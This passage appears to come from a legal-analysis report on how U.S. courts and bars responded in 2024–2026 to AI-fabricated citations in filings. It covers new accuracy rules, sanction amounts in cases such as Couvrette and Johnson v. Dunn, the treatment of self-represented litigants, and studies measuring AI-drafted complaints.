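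The amendment took effect on June 15. The court adopted it without prior consultation and took comments until August 11. A companion order bars Florida courts from imposing their own requirements to disclose AI use or certify accuracy, although they can still warn people about the risks. One circuit had already rescinded its order by June 1 (Chase, 2026, *2026 Admin Order 26-24*).

A Florida signer vouches for the "good grounds" of a document only to the best of their knowledge, information and belief, but the new clause on authorities has no such qualification. Under a literal reading, a signer who cites a nonexistent case has made a false representation, even after a diligent search. The signer's care would then affect whether the judge imposes a sanction and how severe it is.

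The rule also lists the possible sanctions, from a reprimand to contempt, dismissal and payment of the other side's legal fees. The court explained that the local orders had included sanctions provisions, and it wanted no doubt about judges' power to impose sanctions once those orders were gone. The provision is more favorable to the opposing party than federal Rule 11 because it has no 21-day period in which a signer can avoid sanctions by withdrawing a fake citation, and a judge who acts without a motion can still award fees.

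A commentary in the NY Daily Record (2026) called the new wording "a bit surreal" and asked, "Shouldn't that go without saying?" This repeats the redundancy objection, which has some force, but a redundant sentence in a rule that everyone already signs is much less of a burden than hundreds of separate certificates.

Texas proposed something similar on June 26. Under the Texas Supreme Court's *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026), a signer would represent that they "reviewed the filing and verified its accuracy", and that its citations, quotations and holdings "are not fabricated". According to a comment, the court is mainly concerned about AI, but checking matters whether or not anyone used it. The court invited comments until September 1, reserved the right to make changes, and expected the amendments to take effect on October 1, 2026.

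The proposal would also make it easier to sanction a groundless filing. The existing Texas rule requires a filing to be groundless and brought either in bad faith or to harass someone. Under the new wording, any one of the three would be enough. But judges would have to keep sanctions proportionate and, before striking a filing or dismissing a case, try lesser measures or explain why those would not work. That would restrain a judge who wanted to impose "death penalty sanctions" for a first mistake. Unlike Florida's companion order, the Texas proposal does not bar local AI orders.

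In August 2025 the California Supreme Court asked the State Bar to consider adding its AI guidance to the ethics rules for lawyers. It also asked the Bar to consider AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks without a person prompting each step. The State Bar of California's *Agenda Item 6.3* (2026) describes updated guidance that covers agents. The Bar's ethics committee proposed the rule changes in March 2026, according to ABA Journal's *California bar proposes first AI-specific changes to ethics rules*.

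Under the first draft of California's proposed rule, a lawyer "must independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment regarding any output" used in representing a client, according to LawSites' *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026). Taken literally, that would include a chatbot's summary of a meeting. The committee softened the draft after public comments. The June version, in the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), requires professional judgment about inputs and outputs, and still expressly requires lawyers to verify legal authorities.

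The committee left its proposed comment on candour unchanged. The comment would make checking part of a lawyer's duty of candour to the court, including checking that no authority is "fabricated, misstated, or taken out of context". This could be a significant change, because the usual duty covers only knowing falsehoods, while under the California comment failing to check might breach it too. The proposals are not yet in force, and the State Bar of California's *Public Comment* page lists another round of consultation that ends on January 12, 2027.

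The three states' wording would cover different errors. Florida's phrase "accurately cited" plainly covers a case that doesn't exist or a citation that leads to the wrong case, but it less clearly covers a real case that doesn't support the argument. Texas's wording covers invented quotations and holdings but not disputes about how to interpret a real decision. Lawyers will probably argue about whether a holding was fabricated or only read too optimistically. California's wording is the broadest, since overstating a real case can amount to taking it out of context.

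Courts have good practical reasons to ask whether a filing is accurate instead of whether AI was used. A judge with a database can check whether a case exists, but usually can't tell what software drafted a paragraph. Grossman, Grimm and Brown noted that OpenAI had withdrawn its own AI-text detector for low accuracy, and that another detector had wrongly flagged essays by students who were not native English speakers. An accuracy rule also needs no definition of AI, and it applies to a signer who doesn't know that a colleague used a chatbot. But it leaves courts without some information, such as whether a lawyer put a client's secrets into a public tool, which Vaden's order was meant to reveal.

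### Making filers show the source

Lawyers who sign a filing still only promise that someone checked the citations. The 2025 article in National Law Review proposes a "Hyperlink Rule" that would make filers do part of the checking as they write. Every citation in an electronic filing would need a working link to the authority on an official website or in a reputable legal database. A lawyer would find no page to link to for an invented case, and the judge could open every real one with a click. New York's Commercial Division, which hears business disputes, has allowed its judges to require such links since 2020.

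Requiring hyperlinked citations takes little effort and is probably useful, but the article goes too far in claiming that a hallucinated case can't be hyperlinked. The false citation in *Bevins* carried the Westlaw number of a real but unrelated case, so a link built from that number would have opened that case. As the article acknowledges, links also don't show whether a real case supports the argument. The model rule also exempts lawyers who certify that compliance would be an undue burden and, unless a judge orders otherwise, self-represented litigants.

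The 2026 article in National Law Review goes further and proposes requiring lawyers to file a copy of every case they cite. Court software would compare the citations with the copies and reject a filing if any were missing. The article argues that a hallucinated case would have no text, so it could never pass. But in *Mata*, when Castel ordered the lawyers to produce the decisions, they filed the text of six that ChatGPT had written. Software that only matched citations to copies could have accepted all six. To catch them, it would have to check each copy against an independent database of real decisions.

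## 2024 to 2026: how penalties on lawyers grew and what sets their size

For two years after *Mata*, lawyers who filed fabricated citations usually paid no more than about $5,000, the penalty Judge Castel had imposed in that case. In November 2024, a federal judge in Texas fined a lawyer $2,000 in *Gauthier v. Goodyear*. In February 2025, a judge in Wyoming fined three lawyers a total of $5,000 in *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, over a motion in which eight of the nine cited cases did not exist. Judge Dunst in New York put the usual range at $1,500 to $5,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*.

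By October 2026 the largest penalties were far higher. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of these cases. Its largest penalty on American lawyers was $110,204.38, according to *Oregon AI Sanction* (2026), a guide from Vaquill AI, which sells legal data. Other lawyers had lost a client, a lawsuit or the right to appear before a court. But in February 2026 a federal appeals court fined a lawyer only $2,500 for a brief with 16 invented quotations, so the number of fabrications alone can't explain the differences in penalties.

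### Two orders in July 2025

Two federal judges broke with the habit of small fines within eight days of each other.

James Martin Paul had eight related cases in Florida in the spring of 2025, four of them in federal court. A paralegal drafted his papers with ChatGPT, and Paul would "tweak" them without checking the citations. On April 25 an opponent pointed out that the case citations in one complaint were wrong. Paul later agreed that he was on notice from that day, but he went on to file seven more papers containing invented cases or quotations. In one, he answered the opponent's objection by citing a nonexistent case to argue that courts don't dismiss claims over citation errors. In another, his reply to the judge's order to show cause, he misquoted two real decisions on when courts may impose sanctions. He also blamed time pressure for a response he filed 13 days early.

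In *ByoPlanet International, LLC v. Johansson* (2025), Judge Leibowitz of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida opened his ruling with a quotation on candour attributed to Justice Scalia, then disclosed that ChatGPT had made it up. He held that the fabrications by Paul, the plaintiffs' lawyer, after April 25 were intentional, even if Paul's first use of AI had been reasonable, which the judge doubted. He dismissed all four federal cases but allowed the clients to file them again. At that early stage a judge has to treat the facts alleged as true, and Paul could not assure the court that ChatGPT had not invented some of them. Leibowitz also referred Paul to the Florida Bar and ordered him to attach the ruling to any case he filed in the district over the next two years.

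The fee award was the expensive part. Rule 11 alone would have required a motion from the defendants, but Leibowitz also relied on section 1927 and the court's inherent power. Fees under the inherent power must compensate for costs that the misconduct caused. Leibowitz doubted that everything the defendants claimed would qualify, because they would have had to answer some of Paul's papers anyway. Mealey's reported a final award of $85,567.75 in *Judge Sanctions Lawyer $85,567.75 For 'Bad Faith' After Repeated AI Errors* (2025).

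In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), Judge Anna Manasco of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama dealt with far fewer errors. Three lawyers at Butler Snow, a large firm, were defending a former head of Alabama's prison system against a prisoner's lawsuit. Two routine motions about discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, contained five false citations in total. Matthew Reeves, a partner, had asked ChatGPT for cases to support two points and added them to the drafts without checking them, against the firm's policy. William Cranford, who drafted and signed the motions, checked Reeves's additions only for grammar and typing errors. William Lunsford, who led the practice group, allowed his name on both motions without checking their citations.

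Manasco could not use Rule 11, because it does not cover discovery motions, and she doubted that Alabama's candour rule covered statements the lawyers had not known were false. She instead relied on her inherent power, which required bad faith or something "tantamount" to it. She found that all three lawyers had met this standard. Reeves had ignored repeated warnings from courts and his own firm. A spot check would have shown Cranford that something was wrong. Lunsford had neither checked the citations nor asked anyone else to, and within hours of the show-cause order he had asked to skip the hearing.

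She publicly reprimanded the three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to their licensing authorities. She also ordered them to send her ruling to their clients, opponents and judges in every pending case, and to every lawyer at their firm. She wrote that a fine would not be enough because, if fines and embarrassment worked, "there would not be so many cases to cite". That inference is shaky because the cases leave out any lawyers whom earlier fines did deter, and the number of lawyers using chatbots was growing at the same time. Her other reason is better, since the client, a state agency, had learned of the misconduct and kept the lawyers on, so they were not going to lose the work unless a judge removed them.

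Like Cranford, David Schwartz in *Cohen* trusted an experienced colleague's cases, but he received no penalty, while Cranford was removed from a case. Cranford had trusted a colleague's cases twice in a week, and by 2025 lawyers had heard many more warnings about false citations. These differences hardly seem large enough to explain the gap in penalties.

### Oregon's price list

The Oregon Court of Appeals took a more mechanical approach. Lagesen (2025), in *Ringo v. Colquhoun Design Studio, LLC*, set a charge of $500 for each fabricated citation and $1,000 for each false quotation or statement of law. The lawyer in that case had cited two cases that did not exist and attributed an invented rule to one that did, so the calculation was

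2 × $500 + 1 × $1,000 = $2,000.

Lagesen, the court's chief judge, based the amounts on what other state courts had charged. Courts in Illinois and Utah had ordered payments of $1,000. A Georgia court had imposed $2,500, the most its rules allowed, and a California court $10,000. She considered her amounts reasonable for what looked like a first offence. The lawyer had apologised but had not explained how the errors happened, which she took as a reason to expect more errors unless there was a penalty. She struck the brief and gave the clients 28 days to file another. If they kept the same lawyer, the lawyer had to certify that generative AI had not drafted the new brief and that he or she had read every source in it.

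Lagesen did not explain why a false quotation should cost twice as much as a false case, but the difference makes sense because a false quotation takes more work to detect. The reader has to find and read a real decision, whereas a search for an invented case finds nothing. The Oregon Judicial Department now tells AI users to check quotations as well as cases, and to make sure that any paraphrase is "objectively reasonable in light of what the case actually says".

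Fixed fines for each error make penalties predictable and roughly tie them to how much checking the lawyer left to others. But they ignore how much each error matters, so an invented case in a minor footnote draws the same fine as one on which the whole argument depends.

The court treats the calculated fine as a starting point. In *Doiban v. Oregon Liquor and Cannabis Commission*, in March 2026, a brief contained at least 15 fabricated citations and nine fabricated quotations, for a calculated fine of $16,500. The judges capped it at $10,000, Law & Crime reported. Vaquill AI attributes the reduction to the lawyer's detailed explanation, his office's new procedures, and the fact that he had responded before *Ringo* came out. ABA Journal's *Opinion fining lawyer $10,000 for citing hallucinated cases* also mentions his serious health problems.

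### What a fee award adds

*Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* arose from a family dispute over an Oregon winery. Joanne Couvrette was suing two of her brothers in federal court. Her lead lawyer, Stephen Brigandi, was a Californian whom the court had admitted for this case alone. Between January and May 2025, he filed three briefs that cited 15 nonexistent cases and attributed invented quotations to eight real authorities. Judge Mark Clarke called the case "a notorious outlier in both degree and volume", according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors*.

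In December 2025 Clarke borrowed the nine-day-old charges from *Ringo*:

15 × $500 + 8 × $1,000 = $15,500.

Clarke did not think that was enough. "Attorneys weigh risks and rewards for a living", he wrote, in a passage that Vaquill AI quotes, and a lawyer who knows what a fake case will cost might decide that the time saved is worth it. So he also ordered payment of the defendants' fees for dealing with the fabrications. In March 2026 he set these fees at $94,704.38, which was 86% of the $110,204.38 total.

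Brigandi owes the fine and 85% of the fees. Mealey's *Fake Citations Lead To $15,500 Sanction, $94,700 In Costs And Fees* (2026) reports that Clarke charged the other 15% to Timothy Murphy, the local lawyer who had sponsored Brigandi's appearance. Murphy's $14,205.66 share was nearly three times the whole penalty in *Mata*. He had not signed the briefs, and Clarke would not ordinarily expect a local lawyer to verify the lead lawyer's citations. But the court's rules required Murphy to "meaningfully participate", and he had left the briefing entirely to Brigandi.

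A fee award can also replace the fine. In *Williams v. Honl*, Lagesen (2026) considered a brief in which six of the nine cited cases did not contain the quotation or support the point attributed to them. At $1,000 each, fines for those errors would have totaled at least $6,000. She instead ordered the lawyers to pay $8,044.25 to the opponent, with no fine payable to the court.

| Case | False citations | False quotations or statements of law | Oregon charge | Fine ordered | Fees ordered |
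|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ringo* | 2 | 1 | $2,000 | $2,000 | none |
| *Couvrette* | 15 | 8 | $15,500 | $15,500 | $94,704.38 |
| *Doiban* | at least 15 | at least 9 | $16,500 | $10,000 | none |
| *Williams* | none counted | at least 6 | at least $6,000 | none | $8,044.25 |

The lawyers in *Couvrette* and *Doiban* filed almost the same number of fabrications, but the two in *Couvrette* owe eleven times as much as the one in *Doiban*. Most of the gap comes from the opponent's legal fees, which depend on things that have little to do with the sanctioned lawyer's carelessness, such as the opposing lawyer's hourly rate and how long the argument over the citations went on. The opponent must also have a lawyer and ask for the fees. Lagesen noted that her court had not considered fees in its earlier cases because the opponent was self-represented or had not requested them. Charles Ringo, for example,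 also had to deal with invented cases, but he had represented himself and had no legal bill to pass on.

Still, a fee award, unlike a fine paid to the court, compensates someone who lost time, though it is hard to decide which hours should count. In *Williams* the opponent's side billed about 23 hours, but only about three and a half went on the show-cause order and the attempt to replace the brief. Most of the rest went into answering the original brief, work that any appeal would have required. Leibowitz had been wary of awarding fees for that kind of work in *ByoPlanet*. Lagesen allowed them because she had struck the faulty brief, so the opponent would have to answer a second one from scratch.

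Large awards can also be hard to collect. Two of the *ByoPlanet* defendants told the court that by November 2025 Paul had missed a 90-day deadline to pay $36,663 of the fees, according to Law360's *Byoplanet International, LLC v. Knecht* (2025). In June 2026 Clarke ordered Brigandi to explain why he should not be held in contempt for failing to pay the $15,500. Brigandi replied in July that he had never used AI and asked the court to drop the sanctions. The plaintiffs have appealed later rulings in the case to the Ninth Circuit.

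### When the client loses the case

Clarke also permanently dismissed the plaintiffs' claims in *Couvrette*. He could not fine Couvrette herself under Rule 11, but he held her partly responsible based on unrebutted evidence that she often represented herself in court and had probably used AI to draft the briefs. In *Williams*, Lagesen refused to dismiss the appeal because nothing suggested that the client had played any part.

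That is a sensible line, but not every court follows it. Leibowitz dismissed the *ByoPlanet* cases without finding the clients at fault, although he left them free to sue again. In April 2026 the Alabama Supreme Court threw out an appeal because a lawyer's briefs were "grossly deficient", according to *Alabama Justices Toss Case Over Atty's AI-Hallucinated Briefs* (Berg, 2026). Outcomes can vary widely even within one court. In June, Oregon's Supreme Court dismissed a petition over false citations in one case, and in another it fined a party $500 and allowed a corrected filing, according to OPB's *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations* (2026).

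### Candour after discovery

A month before the first *Couvrette* order, the same federal court closed a similar matter without punishing anyone. A law firm in *Green Building Initiative v. Peacock* had filed a brief with two fake citations. The firm promptly admitted the problem and took steps of its own that satisfied the judge, according to NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026), an article from Washington's state bar.

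Brigandi did almost the opposite. After the defendants pointed out two suspicious cases in April 2025, he filed another brief with six more. When they threatened a sanctions motion, he said he would answer it with a notice of errata. His amended briefs removed the invented cases but kept the legal claims those cases had supposedly supported, now without any authority. Clarke called this an attempted "coverup". Candour was not the only difference between Brigandi and the firm in *Green Building*, however, since his filings contained 15 fake cases and the firm's contained two.

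After reading the opponent's brief, the lawyer in *Williams* asked to file an amended version of her own that "corrects the legal standard and citations", without mentioning AI. Lagesen thought the lawyer should have told the court at once that the brief contained fabricated law. But the lawyer admitted it when the court demanded an explanation, and her response was one of Lagesen's reasons for not adding a fine.

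In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a lawyer and his firm appealed a sanction of about $33,000 that a Texas trial judge had imposed for suing without investigating the client's claims. The Fifth Circuit overturned the sanction in January 2026, but the reply brief by Heather Hersh, a colleague at the firm, contained 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. Hersh first told the judges that she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases". *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026) reports that the judges checked the case summaries on the free databases she had named and found none of the invented quotations. Two other products on her list were AI tools. Hersh admitted using AI only when the court asked her directly, and the judges didn't believe her claim that it had merely helped her organise her arguments and shorten paragraphs.

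The court fined Hersh $2,500. Under Oregon's rates, the fine for the quotations alone would have been $16,000. Elrod wrote that the sanction would probably have been lighter if Hersh had accepted responsibility and been more open.

The Ninth Circuit was much harsher in *Lnu v. Blanche* in June 2026. It suspended counsel from practising before it for six months and attributed the severity to a "repeated failure of candor", according to Vaquill AI. It also ruled that a lawyer who replaces a fake case with a real one must tell the court that the first was a hallucination.

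In *After the Hallucination*, Feldman (2026) looked for this pattern in a larger group of cases. He reviewed 100 of the most recent resolved American cases involving lawyers in Charlotin's database, and analysed those with a clear AI connection, a final outcome and enough detail about the lawyer's response. Serious consequences were much more common when lawyers gave misleading explanations, blamed someone else, or filed further errors after they had notice, and markedly less common when lawyers promptly admitted the problem. But candour offered limited protection when the error was highly material, since nearly all of those cases ended in a serious consequence.

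There are good reasons not to attribute all of this correlation to owning up. A lawyer with one wrong citation can admit it fairly easily, while a lawyer with 15 may fear for their career and start making excuses, so small errors could lead to both prompt admissions and mild penalties. Feldman's information about candour also comes largely from the judges who chose the penalties, and a judge who has decided to be severe has some reason to dwell on the lawyer's evasions. Misleading a court is also a violation in its own right, so part of the heavier penalty punishes a second offence. Another bias probably understates the effect of candour, because lawyers who correct a brief before anyone notices may never prompt a ruling, which would keep some of the best outcomes out of the database.

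The rulings themselves are better evidence of cause, since Elrod and the Ninth Circuit judges both wrote that a lack of candour had raised the penalty. In *Johnson*, however, the Butler Snow lawyers admitted the fabrications three days after the show-cause order and apologised repeatedly, but Manasco still disqualified them from the case and publicly reprimanded them. Their remorse helped persuade her not to suspend them, but it did not otherwise reduce the penalty.

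### The dispute over proportionality

*Johnson* soon drew criticism. In *Reasonable or Overreach?*, Artigliere, a retired judge, and Hamilton, a law professor, argued that Manasco had imposed potentially career-altering penalties for what was mostly a failure to check citations (Artigliere and Hamilton, 2025). They pointed out that the motions stated the law correctly, that the opponent lost little beyond the time it took to expose the errors, and that only Reeves knew about ChatGPT. They accepted that checking a citation is easy, but argued that a lawyer who fails to do it has not necessarily acted with contempt for the truth. They also worried that harsh penalties would scare lawyers away from useful tools.

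Their best evidence is how other judges treated similar conduct. Five days before *Johnson*, a bankruptcy judge in *In re Martin* imposed a $5,500 fine after a lawyer filed nonexistent authorities, and sent the lawyer and a senior partner on a training course. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, in May 2025, a retired judge acting as special master asked the plaintiff's lawyers about two suspicious citations. They corrected those two but left other errors in the brief. He ordered their firms to pay about $31,000 and denied the relief they wanted, but declined to penalise or even name the individual lawyers because "justice would not be served by piling on". Judge Xavier Rodriguez, of the federal court in western Texas, has also said that many judges were overreacting.

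Artigliere and Hamilton want judges to rate each case as low, medium or high on four factors: the harm done, each lawyer's culpability, the response after discovery, and the need for deterrence. Mostly low or medium ratings would lead to a corrected filing, a fee award, a written warning or training. Judges would reserve removal from the case and referral to the bar for high ratings. Artigliere and Hamilton expect that this approach would have produced lighter penalties in *Johnson* that differed from one lawyer to the next.

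That seems right, or at least arguable, for Cranford and Lunsford, but it is less convincing for Reeves. The paper's own list of factors that make a lawyer more culpable includes ignoring a firm's policy and disregarding clear warnings, and Reeves had done both in two separate motions.

Manasco had already rejected part of their argument. Butler Snow had asked her to take into account that real cases supported the same points, which she called "a stroke of pure luck". She reasoned that a lighter penalty for being right would tempt lawyers who already felt sure of their conclusion to skip the checking. This is a strong reply, because the existence of a real case has no bearing on how careful the lawyer was, and the opponent has to spend the same time searching either way. In *Williams*, Lagesen quoted a Mississippi judge's point that one party can create a fake brief "at the click of a button",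 while the other side and the court must work through every name and citation. Elrod added that ignorance of the risk, if it had ever been an excuse, no longer was by 2026.

Courts give weaker reasons for why a penalty has to be so heavy. Manasco wrote that she had chosen the least severe sanction likely to deter others, but she had no evidence that removing three lawyers from a case deters more than a $10,000 fine would. The sanction also had effects well outside the case, because clients with no connection to the Alabama prisons received a ruling that condemned their lawyer.

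Judges since then have often weighed much the same factors as Artigliere and Hamilton. The clearest example is *Williams*, where Lagesen based the payment on the opponent's hours and let the client's appeal proceed. She added no fine because the fees were already substantial and she did not expect the lawyer to repeat the misconduct.

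## 2024 to 2026: people who represent themselves

A judge who wants to punish a lawyer can refer the matter to the bar, remove the lawyer from the case or make sure that other clients read the ruling. Self-represented litigants have no licence, clients, firm or malpractice insurer, so a judge can do little except impose financial penalties or sanctions that affect the case itself. Yet they are the largest group in the American record. When Vaquill AI counted the entries in Charlotin's database on October 12, 2026, self-represented litigants accounted for 885 of 1,492 and lawyers for 587. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reported a similar share, about 60%, in June. Many entries record only a warning, and all of them depend on a court noticing the error, so they can't establish which group files fake citations more often. Comparing the two groups can still help in judging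 whether professional penalties deter anyone.

### The same rule, applied more gently

Rule 11's duty of reasonable inquiry also binds people who represent themselves, as one magistrate judge stresses in *Candor, Accuracy, and Responsibility in Court Filings*, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Oklahoma. Judges read these people's complaints generously, but Lipinsky (2024) explained for the Colorado Court of Appeals in *Al-Hamim v. Star Hearthstone, LLC* that this generosity applies to how judges interpret a filing and doesn't excuse breaking procedural rules.

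In practice, the leniency mostly consists of a first warning and smaller sums. In August 2025, the court warned Paul Kimmel, a self-represented defendant in Michigan, that he was "on notice that future use of fictitious citations may result in sanctions". He kept filing them, according to Chief Judge Jarbou's order in *Lothamer Tax Resolution v. Kimmel* (2025), and that December the court sanctioned him $2,900 (The Volokh Conspiracy, *$2900 in Sanctions for AI Hallucinations in Filings by Self-Represented Litigant*, 2025). A warning also makes it hard to claim later not to know that chatbots make up cases. Another plaintiff escaped punishment for at least 17 fake cases, quotations and statements, then filed 13 more. The court wrote that the plaintiff had "exhausted that leniency", in an order that The Volokh Conspiracy published in April 2026.

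Oscar Brownfield, who was suing the Oklahoma school district that employed him, asked a federal court to sanction the district's lawyers for knowingly filing false claims, in a motion that itself cited fictitious cases. The district wanted $7,000 for the time it had spent on the motion, but the magistrate judge fined him $500, according to Bloomberg Law's *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* (2026). The lower amount may not reflect leniency alone. EDRM's *Well-Reasoned "Hallucination" Analysis* (2026) notes that Rule 11 doesn't allow a judge to order reimbursement of the opponent when the court issues the show-cause order on its own initiative, as it did here.

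Courts may uphold sanctions even against people with limited means. In January 2026 a federal judge in Michigan refused to lift $600 in sanctions on a mother and son who pleaded poverty, because they had been careless after earlier warnings (Mealey's, *Judge Won't Reconsider Sanctions For Pro Se Plaintiffs' Misuse Of AI*, 2026).

### From a warning to a filing ban

Many cases end with a warning. In *Mattson v. Rosebud Electric Cooperative*, in November 2025, the defendants pointed out fictitious cases in a self-represented party's filing, and the federal court in South Dakota only issued a warning, according to Charlotin's database. The same day, in *Cotto v. United States*, a federal court in Colorado noted that a cited case did not exist, refused to rely on it and denied the motion. Disregarding an invented case takes a court little effort once someone has found the error, but it is barely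 a penalty, since the case deserved no weight to begin with.

Striking a filing can do more damage. On July 21, 2026, a federal judge in Ann Arbor struck four filings related to self-represented litigants' objections to a magistrate judge's recommendation. Some of the citations supported the opposite of what the filings claimed, and the errors had continued despite warnings and earlier sanctions, according to Mealey's *Judge Strikes 4 Filings After Repeated Errors, 'Factitious Citations'* (2026).

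Some judges restrict a person's future filings. In December 2025, an Ohio federal judge declared a man seeking disability benefits a vexatious litigant, dismissed his case without prejudice, fined him $1,500 and imposed a three-part filing restriction. Mealey's *Noting AI Fabrications, Other Issues, Judge Sanctions Pro Se Disability Claimant* (2025) lists his repeated failure to appear among the reasons, along with the fabricated citations. In May 2026, a Florida appeals court went further in *Avery v. Beauzil* and barred Robert Avery from filing anything without a lawyer. A ban like that prevents someone who can't afford a lawyer from filing at all. Charlotin's entry records only one invented rule and one misrepresented case, so Avery's other conduct probably mattered too.

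The most expensive response is an order to pay the opponent, and two state appeals courts reached very different results on it in 2024.

### Kruse and Al-Hamim

Jonathan Karlen appealed without a lawyer after a Missouri trial court ruled against him in a wage dispute and awarded the other side $91,908 in legal fees. In *Kruse v. Karlen* (2024), the Missouri Court of Appeals found that 22 of the 24 cases he cited were false. They included *Smith v. ABC Corporation* and *Jones v. XYZ Company*, whose generic names should have alerted anyone who read the brief. Karlen apologised and said he had hired an online "consultant" who claimed to be a California lawyer and charged less than 1% of what a lawyer would have cost. He said he hadn't known that the consultant would use AI.

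The brief was unsigned, but Karlen had submitted it in his own name and certified that it followed the rules, so the court held him to Missouri's version of the Rule 11 certificate. It dismissed the appeal and ordered him to pay his opponent $10,000 in damages for a frivolous appeal (Keller, 2024, *Missouri appeals court fines litigant after finding fake, AI-generated cases*). That was twice what two lawyers and their firm had paid in *Mata*. The award was not purely a penalty for fake citations, because Karlen had also failed to file a required appendix after the court ordered it and had submitted an inadequate statement of facts. Either failure would have been enough for dismissal.

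Alim Al-Hamim sued his landlords in Colorado over a carpet that smelled of cat urine. His June 2024 appeal brief cited eight fake cases among real ones. When the judges could not find the eight, they ordered him to produce copies or explain himself. He admitted that he had used AI and had "failed to inspect the brief". The judges affirmed the dismissal of his claims for unrelated reasons and refused to let him file a corrected brief, but they did not sanction him. Judge Lipinsky reasoned that no Colorado appellate court had addressed fake AI citations before and that nothing showed Al-Hamim had previously filed any. He warned that the court might sanction lawyers or self-represented litigants who did so in future.

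Both men apologised, and neither had checked the text he filed. Lipinsky distinguished *Kruse* because Karlen had broken more rules. The opponents' conduct probably mattered too. Kruse had complained about the citations and asked the court to dismiss the appeal, but the landlords' lawyers never mentioned the eight fake cases and did not ask for fees. Lipinsky gave both omissions as reasons for not awarding fees. *Al-Hamim* was also closer to the usual practice at the time. Lipinsky cited five other decisions from 2023 and 2024 that ended in a warning or a reprimand, and *Kruse* was the only harsher one he discussed.

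In *Boatner v. Hickerson*, available on FindLaw, the Missouri court dismissed Terrina Boatner's appeal in a property ownership dispute because her brief contained AI-generated cases and violated several other rules. It ordered her to pay her opponent $10,000, the same amount as in *Kruse*. Legal Newsline dates the decision to June 2, 2026, more than two years after *Kruse*. By then, the largest penalty on American lawyers had passed $110,000.

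### How much AI writing reaches the courts

Two studies from 2026 tried to measure AI use in the complaints that begin federal lawsuits. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, drew 200 civil complaints at random from each year from 2019 to 2026 and ran them through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. Pangram flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023. The flagged share then rose from 1% in 2023 to 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025, and 18% in early 2026.

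The 18% figure covers complaints by lawyers as well as by people representing themselves, although Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* treats it as a share of self-represented filings. The sample probably includes too many lawyers' complaints, because the archive it came from depends on uploads by users who are mostly attorneys, journalists and researchers. If people without lawyers use AI more than lawyers do, the true share for their filings is higher. With only 200 complaints in the sample, a result of 18% is compatible with a true share of about 13% to 24%.

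Georgetown Law objects that the benchmark Shah and Levy cite for Pangram's accuracy did not include legal writing, and that such detectors often wrongly flag writing by non-native English speakers. Pangram wrongly flagged only one of 800 older complaints, which largely answers the first objection. That result is less reassuring on the second, because the sample included relatively few complaints by people without lawyers, the group at risk of being wrongly flagged.

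*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined 12,842 complaints by self-represented plaintiffs in civil rights and certain statutory cases. It estimated AI drafting from three features of style: how much sentence length varies, how often words typical of AI text appear, and how varied the vocabulary is. Some human writers score high on all three, so Cohen-Sasson subtracted the share of high scorers before ChatGPT from the share afterwards. The increase was 13.9 percentage points among complaints written freely, 4.3 points among those on court forms and 9.8 points overall. With different cut-offs for a high score, the first figure ranged from 10.3 to 15.4. People may also have begun to write more like chatbots without using one, which this method would count as AI drafting, and it could miss AI text that was heavily edited.

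Both studies report that self-representation has grown from about 11% of federal civil cases brought by non-prisoners to about 17%, but the cause is less certain. Georgetown Law points to household debt and to cuts in federal consumer and civil rights enforcement in 2025, and notes that filings had been rising since 2021. Shah and Levy find the increase hard to explain without AI, but don't claim to have proved that AI caused it. Neither study counted fabricated citations.

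### Being heard, and who does the checking

AI appeals to people who can't pay a lawyer. It can turn a grievance into a document that a court will accept, and Cohen-Sasson argues that being heard has value even for someone who loses. More people may also win something because more people file. In Shah and Levy's data, the number of self-represented cases that settled within 180 days rose from about 390 a quarter before ChatGPT to more than 900 by mid-2025. The share that settled also rose, from 20% to 23%.

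Complaints flagged as looking AI-written do worse than others. Among the freely written complaints in Cohen-Sasson's sample whose cases had ended, courts dismissed 61.1% of the flagged ones and 53.6% of the rest. Flagged cases also ended more often before the defendant had answered. The flagged complaints contained more legal citations, with a median of 6 per thousand words compared with 4.4 for the rest. Cohen-Sasson suggests that AI may be widening "access to drafting" without widening access to a remedy. The comparison can't show that AI weakened anyone's case, because people with weak claims may most need a chatbot to write them up.

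Liu and colleagues point out that if the filer doesn't check those extra citations, the work passes to opposing lawyers, clerks and judges. In *Al-Hamim* the opponent's lawyers missed the fakes and the court found them. In *Evans v. Robertson*, a Michigan case with no lawyer on either side, Magistrate Judge Stafford found invented citations from both parties and traced one docket number to an unrelated lawsuit, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *I've Seen Fake Cites on Both Sides Now* (2025).

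By mid-2025, self-represented cases in the average court were also generating 158% more docket entries in their first 180 days than before ChatGPT. *Chatbots Open a Legal Can of Worms Over Liability, Ethics and Procedure* (Brown, 2026) reports that one federal judge called AI-generated filings "an existential threat to the federal courts". It also covers an insurer's lawsuit against OpenAI over one woman's many filings.

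Georgetown Law says that this way of talking blames the poor. The data partly support that complaint, since docket entries per case also rose where parties had lawyers, by 23%, compared with 38% where they did not. But it's unclear whether the newcomers are mostly poor, because the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9% after ChatGPT appeared. Riana Pfefferkorn, who analysed Charlotin's database for Stanford, blames the tools, calling it "a scandal that so many have been betrayed by them" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

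### Reasonable inquiry without a subscription

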